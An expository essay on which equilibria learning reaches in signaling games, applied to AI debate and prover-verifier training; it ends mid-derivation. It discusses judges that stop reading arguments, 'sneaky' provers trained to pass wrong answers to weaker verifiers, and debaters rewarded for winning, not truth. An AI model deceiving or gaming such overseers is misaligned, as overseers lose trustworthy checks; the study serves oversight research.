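# Which Equilibria Learning Reaches in Signaling Games, and What This Predicts for Trained Debaters and Provers

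## Signaling games, their equilibria and the basic learning rules

A signaling game is a model of communication between two players, only one of whom knows the relevant facts. The sender observes a hidden state of the world (or knows its own type) and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Philosophers use these games to study how words could acquire meaning without a prior language in which to agree on it. Biologists apply them to begging and alarm calls, and economists apply them to job applicants who advertise their ability. The games usually have more than one equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which no player can do better by changing only their own behavior. Signals carry everything the sender knows in some equilibria and nothing in others. Much of the theory therefore studies which equilibrium players reach when they adjust their behavior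 by trial and error. This question has also mattered in practice since AI researchers began to train models by having one model argue its case before another.

A prover has answered a mathematics question and knows whether its answer is correct. It can send one of two kinds of argument, say a long derivation or a short summary. A judge who cannot solve the problem reads the argument and accepts or rejects the answer. Half of the answers are correct, and the choice of argument does not itself affect either player's payoff. For now, both players get 1 if the judge accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

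These rules don't link derivations to correct answers. The prover could send derivations for correct answers and summaries for wrong ones, and a judge who accepted only derivations would never err. The opposite code would work just as well. But if the judge has come to accept everything, the prover gains nothing by matching the type of argument to whether the answer is correct, and as long as the prover doesn't match them, the judge gains nothing by reading the arguments. The two are then right half the time, and neither can improve on that by changing strategy alone.

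### Two states, two signals, two acts

With free signals and identical payoffs, this is a Lewis signaling game, after the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced it in 1969 to explain how meaning could rest on convention. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, write out the smallest version in full. Nature picks one of two equally likely states, and exactly one act fits each state. A sender strategy fixes a signal for each state, so there are four of them, and a receiver strategy fixes an act for each signal, so there are four of those too. Since both players always receive the same payoff, one number per cell is enough:

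| | R1: signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2 | R2: signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1 | R3: always act 1 | R4: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: state 1 → signal 1, state 2 → signal 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S2: state 1 → signal 2, state 2 → signal 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S3: always signal 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S4: always signal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pairs (S1, R1) and (S2, R2) are the two signaling systems, in which every state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. In (S1, R2) and (S2, R1), each player uses a code that would work with a matching partner, but the two codes do not match, so the receiver is always wrong. In every other pair, the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal, or both, and the receiver is right half the time.

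A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. It is a strict equilibrium if a player who deviates alone always does worse. (S1, R1) is strict because the payoff drops from 1 to 0.5 or 0 if either player deviates alone, and (S2, R2) is strict for the same reason. (S3, R3) is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, because a sender who switches to any other row still gets 0.5, and so does a receiver who switches to any other column. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* lists four such pooling equilibria in pure strategies, which pair S3 or S4 with R3 or R4. Mixtures add infinitely many more. (S1, R3) is not an equilibrium, because S1 is informative and the receiver would do better by acting on the signal.

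Pooling can still yield a high payoff. Skyrms points out in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that if one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores every signal and always picks the act for that state gets an average payoff of 0.9. A judge who accepts everything from a prover that is right nine times in ten gets the same score, even though no information passes between them.

Ordinary equilibrium analysis cannot choose between the two signaling systems, since swapping the names of the signals turns one into the other. It also doesn't rule out pooling, which is a Nash equilibrium just as perfect communication is. The problem is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that a game can even have uncountably many Nash equilibria.

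Requiring equilibria to be strict leaves only the signaling systems here, and economists also rank equilibria by other criteria, such as payoff dominance and risk dominance. But strictness describes what happens when players already at an equilibrium deviate from it. It does not show whether players who start elsewhere will ever reach that equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues warn against concluding that signaling will always evolve just because only signaling systems are evolutionarily stable.

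### Partial pooling

With three states, three signals and three acts, a new class of equilibrium appears. Let the sender send signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2. In state 3 it sends signal 2 with probability x and signal 3 with probability 1 − x. The receiver answers signals 2 and 3 with act 3, and answers signal 1 with act 1 with probability y and with act 2 otherwise. The receiver is then always right in state 3, right with probability y in state 1, and right with probability 1 − y in state 2. If the states are equally likely, the average payoff is

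(1/3)·1 + (1/3)·y + (1/3)·(1 − y) = 2/3,

whatever x and y are. Total pooling would pay 1/3 and a signaling system 1.

This is a partial pooling equilibrium. The players have enough signals for a perfect code, but they use two for state 3 and only one for states 1 and 2 together. Suppose x and y both lie strictly between 0 and 1. A sender who tried signal 3 in state 2 would get act 3, which is wrong, and would lose the successes that signal 1 sometimes brought in that state. A receiver who began to answer signal 3 with act 2 would always be wrong, because the sender still uses that signal only in state 3. To separate states 1 and 2, both players must change at the same time. None of these equilibria is strict, since the sender can shift x and the receiver can shift y without changing the payoff.

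Every choice of x and y between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium, so these equilibria form a square. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) counts nine such squares (three choices for the state that shares no signal, times three for the signal the other two share) and six signaling systems. It also finds that Nash equilibria in this game have payoffs of only 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. At 1/2, each state uses two signals and each signal is used for two states. At 2/3, there are several families besides the squares. In one of them, one state has its own signal and the players guess between the other two.

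### When interests conflict

So far the prover and judge have had a common interest. Now the prover gets a payoff of 1 whenever the judge accepts, whether or not the answer is correct. If sending an argument still doesn't lower the prover's payoff, and the judge accepts derivations more often than summaries, the prover will send a derivation every time, and derivations will no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In equilibrium, therefore, the judge must accept all the arguments the prover uses with the same probability.

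This can change when sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, reviews models in which a signal can be honest if it sufficiently lowers the payoff of senders who would otherwise abuse it. Suppose giving a derivation for a correct answer doesn't affect the prover's payoff, but faking one for a wrong answer reduces it by c. If c is above 1, faking always leaves the prover worse off. There is then a separating equilibrium, in which each type of sender sends a different signal. The prover gives derivations only with correct answers, and the judge accepts them all.

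If c is only 0.4, that arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, because a prover with a wrong answer would gain 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 by faking a derivation. But there can still be an equilibrium in which derivations convey some information. Suppose one answer in three is correct, provers with wrong answers fake a derivation half the time, and the judge accepts 40% of derivations and no summaries. Of every six answers, two are correct and come with derivations, two are wrong and come with faked derivations, and two are wrong and come with summaries. An answer with a derivation is therefore equally likely to be right or wrong, so the judge does equally well by accepting or rejecting it. A prover with a wrong answer has a 40% chance of acceptance if it fakes a derivation, which only offsets c, so neither the prover nor the judge can gain by deviating.

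This is a hybrid equilibrium, in which some senders mix honest and dishonest signals and receivers trust a signal only part of the time. The summaries still reveal some wrong answers, but in this example the judge is right in two cases out of three, which is no better than rejecting everything. Provers with correct answers benefit, because the judge now sometimes accepts their answers. Pooling also remains possible. Huttegger and colleagues note that in the economist Michael Spence's job-market model, an equilibrium in which nobody signals and nobody listens exists at every level of signaling cost.

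### Three learning rules

To find out where players end up, one has to say how they learn. The most widely studied rule, the replicator dynamics, describes two very large populations, one of senders and one of receivers, who meet at random. Let xᵢ be the share of senders who use strategy Sᵢ and yⱼ the share of receivers who use Rⱼ. Write uᵢ for the average payoff of Sᵢ against the current receivers, vⱼ for that of Rⱼ against the current senders, and ū and v̄ for the averages across each population. Then

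dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)

A strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. This process can model differential reproduction or imitation of successful players. In the two-state game, the payoff difference between S1 and S2, u₁ − u₂, equals the difference between the shares of R1 and R2, y₁ − y₂, so senders earn more with whichever of the two codes is more common among receivers. Suppose the senders are 40% S1 and 20% each of the rest, and the receivers are 50% R1, 30% R2 and 10% each of R3 and R4. Then S1 earns 0.6, S2 earns 0.4, the two pooling strategies earn 0.5, and the average is 0.52. The share of S1 grows, the share of S2 shrinks quickly, and the shares of the pooling strategies shrink slowly.

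Which equilibrium the populations reach depends on the starting shares. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium, or of a set of equilibria, is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends there. If we leave out the pooling strategies and let x be the share of S1 among the senders and y the share of R1 among the receivers, the equations become dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1). If x and y add up to more than 1, the populations end in the signaling system (S1, R1), and if they add up to less, in (S2, R2). For example, populations that start with 70% S1 and only 40% R1 still end in (S1, R1). Each basin covers half of the square of possible starting points, and the line between them has no area. When nothing is known about the start, the size of a basin roughly measures how likely its equilibrium is, but only if all starting points are equally plausible.

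The replicator equations have a blind spot. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, and where all strategies in use earn the same, nothing moves. Signaling games have whole lines and squares of such resting points, and there, as *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* explains, small disturbances such as mutation can decide the outcome. The selection-mutation dynamics add a constant flow of random switches:

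dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū) + ε (1 − n xᵢ)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ (vⱼ − v̄) + δ (1 − m yⱼ)

Here n and m are the numbers of sender and receiver strategies, and ε and δ are the two mutation rates. The added term pushes all strategies toward equal shares. With four strategies and ε = 0.01, it raises the share of an extinct strategy at a rate of 0.01 and lowers the share of a strategy that everyone uses at a rate of 0.03. As the mutation rates go to zero, the equations approach the replicator dynamics, but even at tiny rates their resting points can be quite different from those of the replicator dynamics.

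Roth-Erev reinforcement describes two individuals instead of two populations. Each chooses an action with probability proportional to the reward that action has accumulated. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) restates the rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with one color of ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with one color for each act. Every urn starts with one ball of each color. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal of that color. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act of that color. Both put their balls back, and only if the act fits the state does each add another ball of the same color to the urn just used.

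Suppose the first round succeeds with signal 1 in state 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two balls for signal 1 and one for signal 2, so the chance of sending signal 1 in that state has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. A second such success raises it to 3/4. But if the urn held 200 balls for signal 1 and 100 for signal 2, one more success would raise the chance only from 0.667 to 0.668. Early luck therefore has a large effect, and learning slows as experience accumulates.

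To learn this way, a player only has to register its own payoffs, and need not even know that another player exists. Because the draws are random, the same initial urns can lead to different equilibria on different runs. Each starting point therefore has some probability of reaching each equilibrium, whereas under the replicator dynamics it always leads to the same outcome.

### Debate and prover-verifier games

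*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for overseeing AI systems whose answers a human cannot check directly. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The debaters are the senders and the judge is the receiver, although this judge sees the question as well as the signals. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is rewarded for winning, not for telling the truth. The scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will therefore try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium yields correct answers to almost all questions.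 If only some equilibria do, whether the answers are correct depends on which equilibrium training reaches. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a current version of debate. One language model plays both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A weaker model votes eight times on whether the generator's answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share r of the votes it wins, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's weights never change, so only the senders learn.

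In a prover-verifier game the receiver usually learns too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a powerful prover, the sender, against a weaker verifier, the receiver. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting it to answer "yes", so their interests coincide when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no. The aim is a verifier that the right proof can always convince when the true answer is yes (completeness) and that no proof can convince when it is no (soundness). *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game to language models that solve school mathematics problems. The prover is rewarded for convincing solutions, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays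 the "sneaky" one. The verifier learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) leaves the solving to a separate, fixed model and trains a translator to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. The translator is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, while a sneaky counterpart again argues for wrong answers.

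Both language-model versions rest on theorems about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other best-responds to it. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the equilibria of their game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If both players choose at the same time, every complete and sound protocol is still a Nash equilibrium, but there are also Nash equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can set up a protocol alone.

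## Proofs about large populations with common interests

### Why every path settles down

In a Lewis signaling game, the replicator dynamics never lower the average payoff. Call that average W. Sender and receiver get the same payoff in every meeting, so W is the average in both populations. It changes when the mix of senders changes and when the mix of receivers changes:

dW/dt = Σ uᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) + Σ vⱼ (dyⱼ/dt)

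Substituting the replicator equations gives

dW/dt = Σ xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² + Σ yⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)²

The first sum is the variance of payoffs among senders, and the second is the variance among receivers. Variances are never negative, so W rises as long as some strategies in use earn more than others, and it is constant only at a rest point. In the earlier example, 40% of senders use S1 and 50% of receivers use R1. The first sum is then 0.0056 and the second is 0.0076, so W, which is 0.52, is rising at a rate of 0.0132. This argument fails when interests conflict, because a strategy that spreads among senders may lower the payoff of receivers.

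Since W can only rise, the populations cannot cycle, but they could still move slowly forever along a line of rest points. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006) cites two theorems from the early 1980s that rule this out by showing that, in games with identical payoffs, every path converges to a single rest point. If all strategies are present at the start, that point must also be a Nash equilibrium, since a strategy that earned more than the average there would still be growing.

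So W always increases as the populations change, and they always stop changing eventually. But they may stop at a local maximum, where no small change increases W, even though a much better equilibrium exists elsewhere.

### Two equally likely states

With two equally likely states there is no such trap. One can check this by adding a few individuals with other strategies at each rest point. While a strategy is rare, its share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. These rates are eigenvalues of the linearized equations, which describe how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. There are six eigenvalues because three shares can vary freely in each of the two populations.

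At the signaling system (S1, R1), everyone earns 1. A rare S2 sender earns 0, so S2 shrinks at a rate of 1, and the two pooling strategies earn 0.5, so they each shrink at a rate of 0.5. The same holds for receivers. All six eigenvalues are therefore negative (−1 twice and −0.5 four times), so the signaling system is a sink, meaning that populations that start close enough return to it. At the mismatched pair (S1, R2), everyone earns 0 and any other strategy does better, so all six eigenvalues are positive and every disturbance grows.

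The pooling equilibria are the states in which S1 and S2 are equally common among senders and R1 and R2 are equally common among receivers, so that neither code has an advantage. Let a be the share of each code among senders and b the share of each among receivers. If S1 becomes slightly more common than S2, R1 starts to earn more than R2, and as R1 spreads, S1 earns more too. The first code's lead then grows at a rate of √(ab). If a or b is zero, all eigenvalues are zero and the linear analysis can't determine whether the equilibrium is stable. But as Huttegger and colleagues point out, a small group of S1 senders and R1 receivers still earns 0.5 against everyone else and 1 against each other, so it spreads.

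Every equilibrium except the two signaling systems is therefore unstable. Huttegger (2007) proved in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that the starting points that do not lead to a signaling system have a total volume of zero and that, by symmetry, each of the two signaling systems attracts half of the rest. The exceptions are like the line between the two basins in the simplified game above, because a population would have to start exactly on it. Escape from pooling can still be slow. If each code makes up only 1% of each population, the lead initially grows at a rate of 0.01, a hundredth of the rate at which S2 dies out near (S1, R1).

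For some time it seemed that this result might hold generally. The economist Karl Wärneryd proved in 1993 that in Lewis signaling games of any size, signaling systems are the only evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning that any small group of mutants eventually does worse than the natives. If everyone in a population uses the same pure strategy, signaling systems are also the only neutrally stable strategies, meaning that mutants may do as well as the natives but not better. Wärneryd argued from this that trial and error would lead to perfect signaling in the long run. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", and later asked how far the positive results behind that claim would generalize.

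### When one state is more common

They fail even in the smallest game if one state is more likely than the other. If state 1 occurs with probability p > 1/2, a receiver who always chooses act 1 earns p on average, whatever the senders do.

Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, examine a truncated game that makes the trap easy to see. They leave out the senders who always send the same signal and the receivers who always choose act 2. Suppose all receivers always choose act 1. Both kinds of sender earn p, so selection does not favor either code. Let x be the share of senders who use S1. A receiver who starts to listen and uses R1 will be right whenever the sender uses S1, which gives a payoff of x. A receiver who uses R2 gets 1 − x. Both do worse than the receivers who ignore the signals if

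1 − p < x < p.

With p = 0.9, a receiver therefore gains from listening only if more than 90% of senders already use the same code. With p = 0.6, the threshold is 60%. A judge faces the same problem when provers are right nine times in ten. Reading their arguments would improve its decisions only if nearly all provers already used the same code, and provers have no reason to converge on one while the judge accepts everything.

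The equilibria with x between 1 − p and p form a line segment, and the points inside it are stable in a weak sense. After a small disturbance, the few listeners die out again and the populations settle at a nearby point on the segment, though usually not the one they left. Huttegger shows that an open set of starting points also leads to such outcomes in the full game. This set has positive volume, so a population could easily start there by chance. As p approaches 1, the segment grows to cover almost all possible mixes of the two codes, but the payoff lost by ignoring the signals also shrinks.

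### When there are three or more states

With three states, the trap appears even if the states are equally likely. It consists of the squares of partial pooling equilibria described above, where everyone earns 2/3. In the earlier example, senders use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2. In a population, x is the share of senders who use signal 2 rather than signal 3 for state 3, and y is the share of receivers who answer signal 1 with act 1 rather than act 2.

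At the corner where x = 0 and y = 1, nobody sends signal 2 and nobody performs act 2. Suppose a few mutant senders use signal 2 for state 2, and a few mutant receivers answer it with act 2. Against native receivers, mutant and native senders both fail in state 2 and earn 2/3. Mutant receivers also earn 2/3 against native senders, who never send signal 2. When two mutants meet, they earn 1, so the mutants spread and the populations move to a signaling system. Huttegger and colleagues show that each of the other three corners also has its own signaling system that can invade in this way.

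Inside the square, signal 2 is no longer free. The share x of native senders use it for state 3, and the mutant receivers misunderstand them. The mutant senders also lose something, because they have given up signal 1 in state 2, which the share 1 − y of receivers would have understood. While mutants are rare, their payoffs relative to the natives' 2/3 are

mutant senders: −(1 − y)/3

mutant receivers: −x/3

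Both are zero at the corner and negative everywhere inside the square. At the centre, where x = y = 1/2, both equal −1/6. The values at the centre are the same for the strategies that invade at the other three corners. In the game restricted to the natives and these invaders, all eigenvalues at the centre are therefore −1/6, except for two zeros that correspond to movement within the square. The remaining strategies of the full game don't make invasion easier, because none of them does better against the natives.

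A large enough group of mutants could still invade. At the centre, mutant receivers would overtake all the natives if more than a third of senders were mutants, while near the corner a tiny group would be enough.

This explains how the square can have a basin of positive size without being an attractor. A set is an attractor only if all starting points sufficiently close to it lead to it, and every region around the square, however small, includes points near the corners from which the populations escape. But each interior point of the square is surrounded by a small region of positive volume in which all starting points lead to the square. Huttegger's proof uses center-manifold theory, which describes what happens near rest points where some eigenvalues are zero. In the full game, each population has 27 strategies, so the state of both populations has 52 dimensions. At an interior point,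 two eigenvalues are zero and the other 50 are negative. By this theory, nearby paths approach a surface associated with the two zero eigenvalues, which here is the square itself. Since every point on the square is a rest point, each nearby path converges to one of them.

Pawlowitsch reached the same conclusion independently in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (2008). She started from a simulation in which Martin Nowak and David Krakauer had seen populations settle on languages with ambiguous words, which seemed to contradict Wärneryd's theorem. The conflict disappears once individuals in the same population can use different strategies. A mixture of pure strategies can resist mutants that could exploit each strategy on its own, as the mixture of two kinds of native sender does inside the square.

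Pawlowitsch also shows that an equilibrium is neutrally stable exactly when it meets two conditions. First, it must not have both an unused signal and an unused act, since mutants could link them, as they do at the corners. Second, roughly speaking, ambiguity must not run in both directions. Two states may share a signal if senders have no other signal for them, and two signals may mean the same state if senders use them for nothing else. But if senders use the same two signals at random for the same two states, mutants can assign one signal to each state and do no worse against the natives. The second condition excludes the equilibria in which one state has its own signal and the players guess between the other two. Total pooling is also not neutrally stable when the states are equally likely, so a population that gets stuck will still communicate some information.

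Hofbauer and Huttegger describe a stable trap for any number n of equally likely states, in which senders use n − 1 signals for a single state and the remaining signal for all the other states. The average payoff is 2/n. With ten states, the players are right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 100% for a signaling system.

Huttegger's theorem covers every Lewis signaling game with three or more states, including those with unequal probabilities. *Robustness in Signaling Games* extends the basic results to several other evolutionary dynamics, so they do not depend on the exact form of the replicator equations. Suboptimal equilibria still attract a set of starting points with positive volume when some signals are more costly than others, according to *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*. None of these proofs gives the size of that volume.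 In Huttegger and colleagues' simulations of the three-state game, it was about 5%.

### Mutation with two states

Once a population has reached the square, selection no longer moves it along the square, so small random changes can add up and eventually bring it to a corner, where a signaling system can invade. Huttegger concludes that partial communication can persist under selection but not under this kind of drift.

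The underlying problem is that the replicator dynamics of signaling games are not structurally stable. In a structurally stable system, a slight change in the equations shifts the rest points a little but leaves the overall picture the same. When a system has whole lines or squares of rest points, even the slightest change can destroy nearly all of them, and those that remain may be stable or unstable, depending on the change.

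The selection-mutation dynamics are an obvious choice. With mutation rates ε for senders and δ for receivers, all paths still settle down, because a slightly different quantity now rises:

V = W + ε Σ log xᵢ + δ Σ log yⱼ

The logarithms fall without limit as any strategy's share approaches zero, so no strategy can disappear. Hofbauer and Huttegger prove that when mutation rates are small, all rest points lie close to Nash equilibria of the game, and exactly one lies near each signaling system. That rest point is still a sink.

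For two equally likely states, mutation changes little. W is the same at all pooling equilibria, so they differ only in the logarithms, which are largest when all strategies are equally common. Only that point remains of the whole continuum, and it is unstable. In a closely related model, Huttegger and colleagues calculate that if 1% of offspring mutate, 98.7% of senders and receivers end up using the dominant code. Random behavior becomes stable only if a third of offspring mutate.

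If one state is more likely, the two mutation rates work against each other. Return to the truncated game, and suppose nearly all receivers always choose act 1. Let the share of S1 senders be 1/2 + z, where z is a small lead over S2. Mutation keeps producing a few R1 and R2 receivers at rate δ, and selection removes them at rates p − 1/2 − z and p − 1/2 + z. Their shares settle at about

R1: δ / (p − 1/2 − z)

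R2: δ / (p − 1/2 + z)

R1 is more common by about 8δz/(2p − 1)². These extra listeners favor S1 senders and increase the lead z at a rate equal to a quarter of that difference, or 2δz/(2p − 1)². Meanwhile, mutation among senders pulls their two codes back toward equal shares and reduces the lead at a rate of 2εz. The lead grows, and communication gets started, only if

δ/ε > (2p − 1)².

Below this threshold, a state with almost no communication is a sink. The signaling systems are sinks too, so the outcome depends on where the populations start. At or above the threshold, Hofbauer and Huttegger show that almost every start in the truncated game leads to a signaling system. They also analyze the full game, where the threshold is 2(2p − 1)²/(1 − 2p + 2p²). It is considerably higher:

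| Probability of the likelier state | Threshold for δ/ε, truncated game | Threshold for δ/ε, full game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.96 |

If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, receivers in the full game must therefore experiment about one and a half times as much as senders to make communication reliable. Hofbauer and Huttegger give the example of a receiver species that may respond too slowly to the senders' experiments because its generation time is much longer than theirs. *Some dynamics of signaling games* describes equal mutation rates as sufficient, but that is true in general only of the truncated game. In the full game, equal rates are below the formula's threshold when p exceeds about 0.79. The state without communication is proved to be stable below the threshold in both games. The evidence that almost every path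 in the full game reaches a signaling system when the threshold is exceeded is partly numerical.

### Mutation with three states

For three equally likely states, mutation appears to remove the trap. The full equations have 52 dimensions and are too unwieldy to analyze near the squares, so *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* uses a simplified model with 12. This model follows the probability of each signal in each state and of each act after each signal, rather than 27 complete strategies in each population. In it, mutation reduces each square of partial pooling equilibria to a rest point near the square's centre, which is unstable for every ratio of the two small mutation rates. Disturbances grow in two independent directions if neither rate is more than twice the other, and in one direction otherwise.

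Despite this instability, a population could spend a long time near partial pooling and look as if it had settled there. In an earlier calculation for the restricted game with six strategies on each side, Huttegger and colleagues found that disturbances grow at a rate of about 0.003 at 1% mutation. Without mutation, populations near the centre approach the square at a rate of 1/6, more than fifty times as fast. In the 12-dimensional model with equal rates, the speed of escape is about twice the mutation rate, so populations stay longer when mutation is rarer.

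The proof also has gaps. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* does not rule out further rest points near the partial pooling equilibria, some of which might be stable. Extensive numerical searches found none, and a topological count of the known rest points matches the total expected if the list is complete. No comparable analysis exists for four or more states, though the same basic features seem likely to carry over. For three or more states with unequal probabilities, Hofbauer and Huttegger expect that some open sets of starting points will not reach a signaling system even with mutation, because receivers again have a best guess that lets them ignore the signals.

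All these results assume that mutation is equally likely to produce every strategy. Huttegger and colleagues warn that a tendency to copy the majority would have quite different effects. The positive results for mutation therefore apply to populations that keep trying every strategy at a steady rate, and they are strongest when the states are equally likely.

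## Proofs about individual learners: reinforcement and gradient methods

The starting shares determine the outcome under the replicator dynamics. The outcome for two urn learners also depends on chance, so a proof has to cover almost every possible run.

### Urn learners with two states

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, Roth-Erev reinforcement leads to a signaling system with probability one, so the share of successful rounds approaches 100%. If every urn starts with one ball of each color, the two signaling systems are equally likely to emerge. Other starting numbers change these odds, but the players still learn to signal as long as every urn starts with at least one ball of each color.

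The proof uses the fact that sender and receiver always add balls together. Call the signals A and B. Whenever the sender adds a ball for signal A in state 1, the receiver adds one for act 1 after signal A, so the sender's four counts also describe the receiver's urns. Let x₁A be the share of the sender's balls that link state 1 to signal A, and define x₁B, x₂A and x₂B in the same way. The quantity

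Q = x₁A x₂B − x₁B x₂A

measures how strongly the signals depend on the state. It is zero if the sender uses the signals in the same proportions in both states, and it is 1/4 or −1/4 in the two signaling systems. The chance of success in the next round is

1/2 + Q²/(2D),

where D is the product of four shares: those of the balls for state 1, for state 2, for signal A and for signal B. Suppose the sender's urn for state 1 holds four balls for A and one for B, and the urn for state 2 holds two for A and three for B. Then Q is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1, D is 0.06, and the players succeed 58% of the time.

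On average, reinforcement pushes Q away from zero, except when Q is exactly zero. Each new ball also matters less as the urns fill up, so the players might get stuck near pooling. Argiento and colleagues show that random draws prevent this. After n rounds, there is at least an even chance that the draws will carry Q to a distance of about 1/√n from zero. From there, Q has some fixed minimum chance of never coming close to zero again. Q keeps getting new chances to escape in this way, so the probability that it stays near zero forever is zero. A separate argument shows that no state or signal ends up with a vanishing share of the successes.

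General theorems about Roth-Erev reinforcement do not settle which equilibria it reaches in Lewis signaling games. Beggs (2005) showed that when all players learn this way, they eventually abandon dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. But Lewis signaling games have no dominated strategies. Huttegger and colleagues explain that the average motion of Roth-Erev reinforcement follows a version of the replicator dynamics in which growth rates are divided by the average payoff. Hopkins and Posch (2005) proved that the process has zero probability of converging to an unstable rest point of these dynamics. Their result does not carry over to signaling games, because the unstable rest points there form surfaces instead of being isolated.

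### Urn learners with more states

Argiento and colleagues left the case of three states open. Some simulation runs seemed to end in partial pooling, but urn learning is so slow that these runs might not have converged yet. Hu and colleagues later proved that urn learning can end in partial pooling.

Let xᵢⱼ be the share of balls that link state i to signal j, xᵢ the total share for state i, and zⱼ the total share for signal j. Hu and colleagues define the communication potential as

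H = Σ xᵢⱼ² / (xᵢ zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and a signal. In state i, the sender chooses signal j with probability xᵢⱼ/xᵢ, and the receiver answers it correctly with probability xᵢⱼ/zⱼ. Each term of H is therefore the chance of succeeding with signal j in state i. With M equally likely states, the chance of success in the next round is H/M. H is 1 when the signals carry no information and can rise to the number of states or the number of signals, whichever is smaller.

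The average motion of the urns again has the form of a replicator equation:

dxᵢⱼ/dt = xᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ/(xᵢ zⱼ) − H)

Here, pairs of a state and a signal compete instead of whole strategies. H never falls on average, even with random draws, and Hu and colleagues prove that the urns approach the set of rest points.

The outcome of learning can be drawn as a graph, with a line between a state and a signal if that pair keeps succeeding forever. Hu and colleagues prove that learning has a positive probability of ending in any graph where every state and every signal has at least one line, and every connected piece contains only one state or only one signal. With two states and two signals, only the signaling systems meet these conditions. With three or more states, partial pooling does too.

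Take four states and four signals, as in an example that Huttegger and colleagues draw. State 1 has signal 1 to itself. State 2 has two synonyms, signals 2 and 3. States 3 and 4 share signal 4, which is a bottleneck because the receiver can only guess between them. If the receiver answers signal 4 with act 3 with probability y, the average payoff is

(1 + 1 + y + (1 − y))/4 = 3/4.

The pattern has three connected pieces, and each contributes 1 to H. The final success rate is therefore always the number of pieces divided by the number of states. With ten states and ten signals, learning can end at a success rate of 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, each with positive probability, even if every urn starts with one ball of each color.

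Urn learners can stay in such a pattern because a missing link becomes very hard to establish. Suppose a state's urn and a signal's urn each hold 100 balls, and only one ball in each stands for linking that state to that signal. To strengthen the link when the state occurs, both players must draw their linking ball, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. This chance shrinks as the urns fill with other balls. If each urn gains one ball every time its state or signal comes up, the chances for all future rounds add up to only about 1%, so the players will probably never strengthen the link again.

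When all signals and acts are in use, the condition on the pieces matches Pawlowitsch's condition for neutral stability. The partial pooling equilibria that can trap large populations can therefore also trap two urn learners. The proof assumes equally likely states and doesn't establish how often learners get trapped. For unequal probabilities, Argiento and colleagues had only simulations, which suggest that even in the two-state game the receiver may learn to ignore the signals and always choose the act for the more likely state.

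### From reinforcement to policy gradients

AI developers do not train models with urns, but some of their methods are close relatives of the replicator dynamics. The connection is easiest to see in a learning rule named after the economist John Cross. The learner keeps a probability pₐ for each action a. If a earns a payoff r between 0 and 1, pₐ rises by s·r·(1 − pₐ), and the probability of every other action b falls by s·r·p_b, where s is a small step size. Thus pₐ rises when the learner chooses a and falls when it chooses something else. If uₐ is the average payoff of a and ū is the learner's overall average, the expected change in pₐ is

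s [pₐ uₐ (1 − pₐ) − pₐ Σ p_b u_b] = s pₐ (uₐ − ū),

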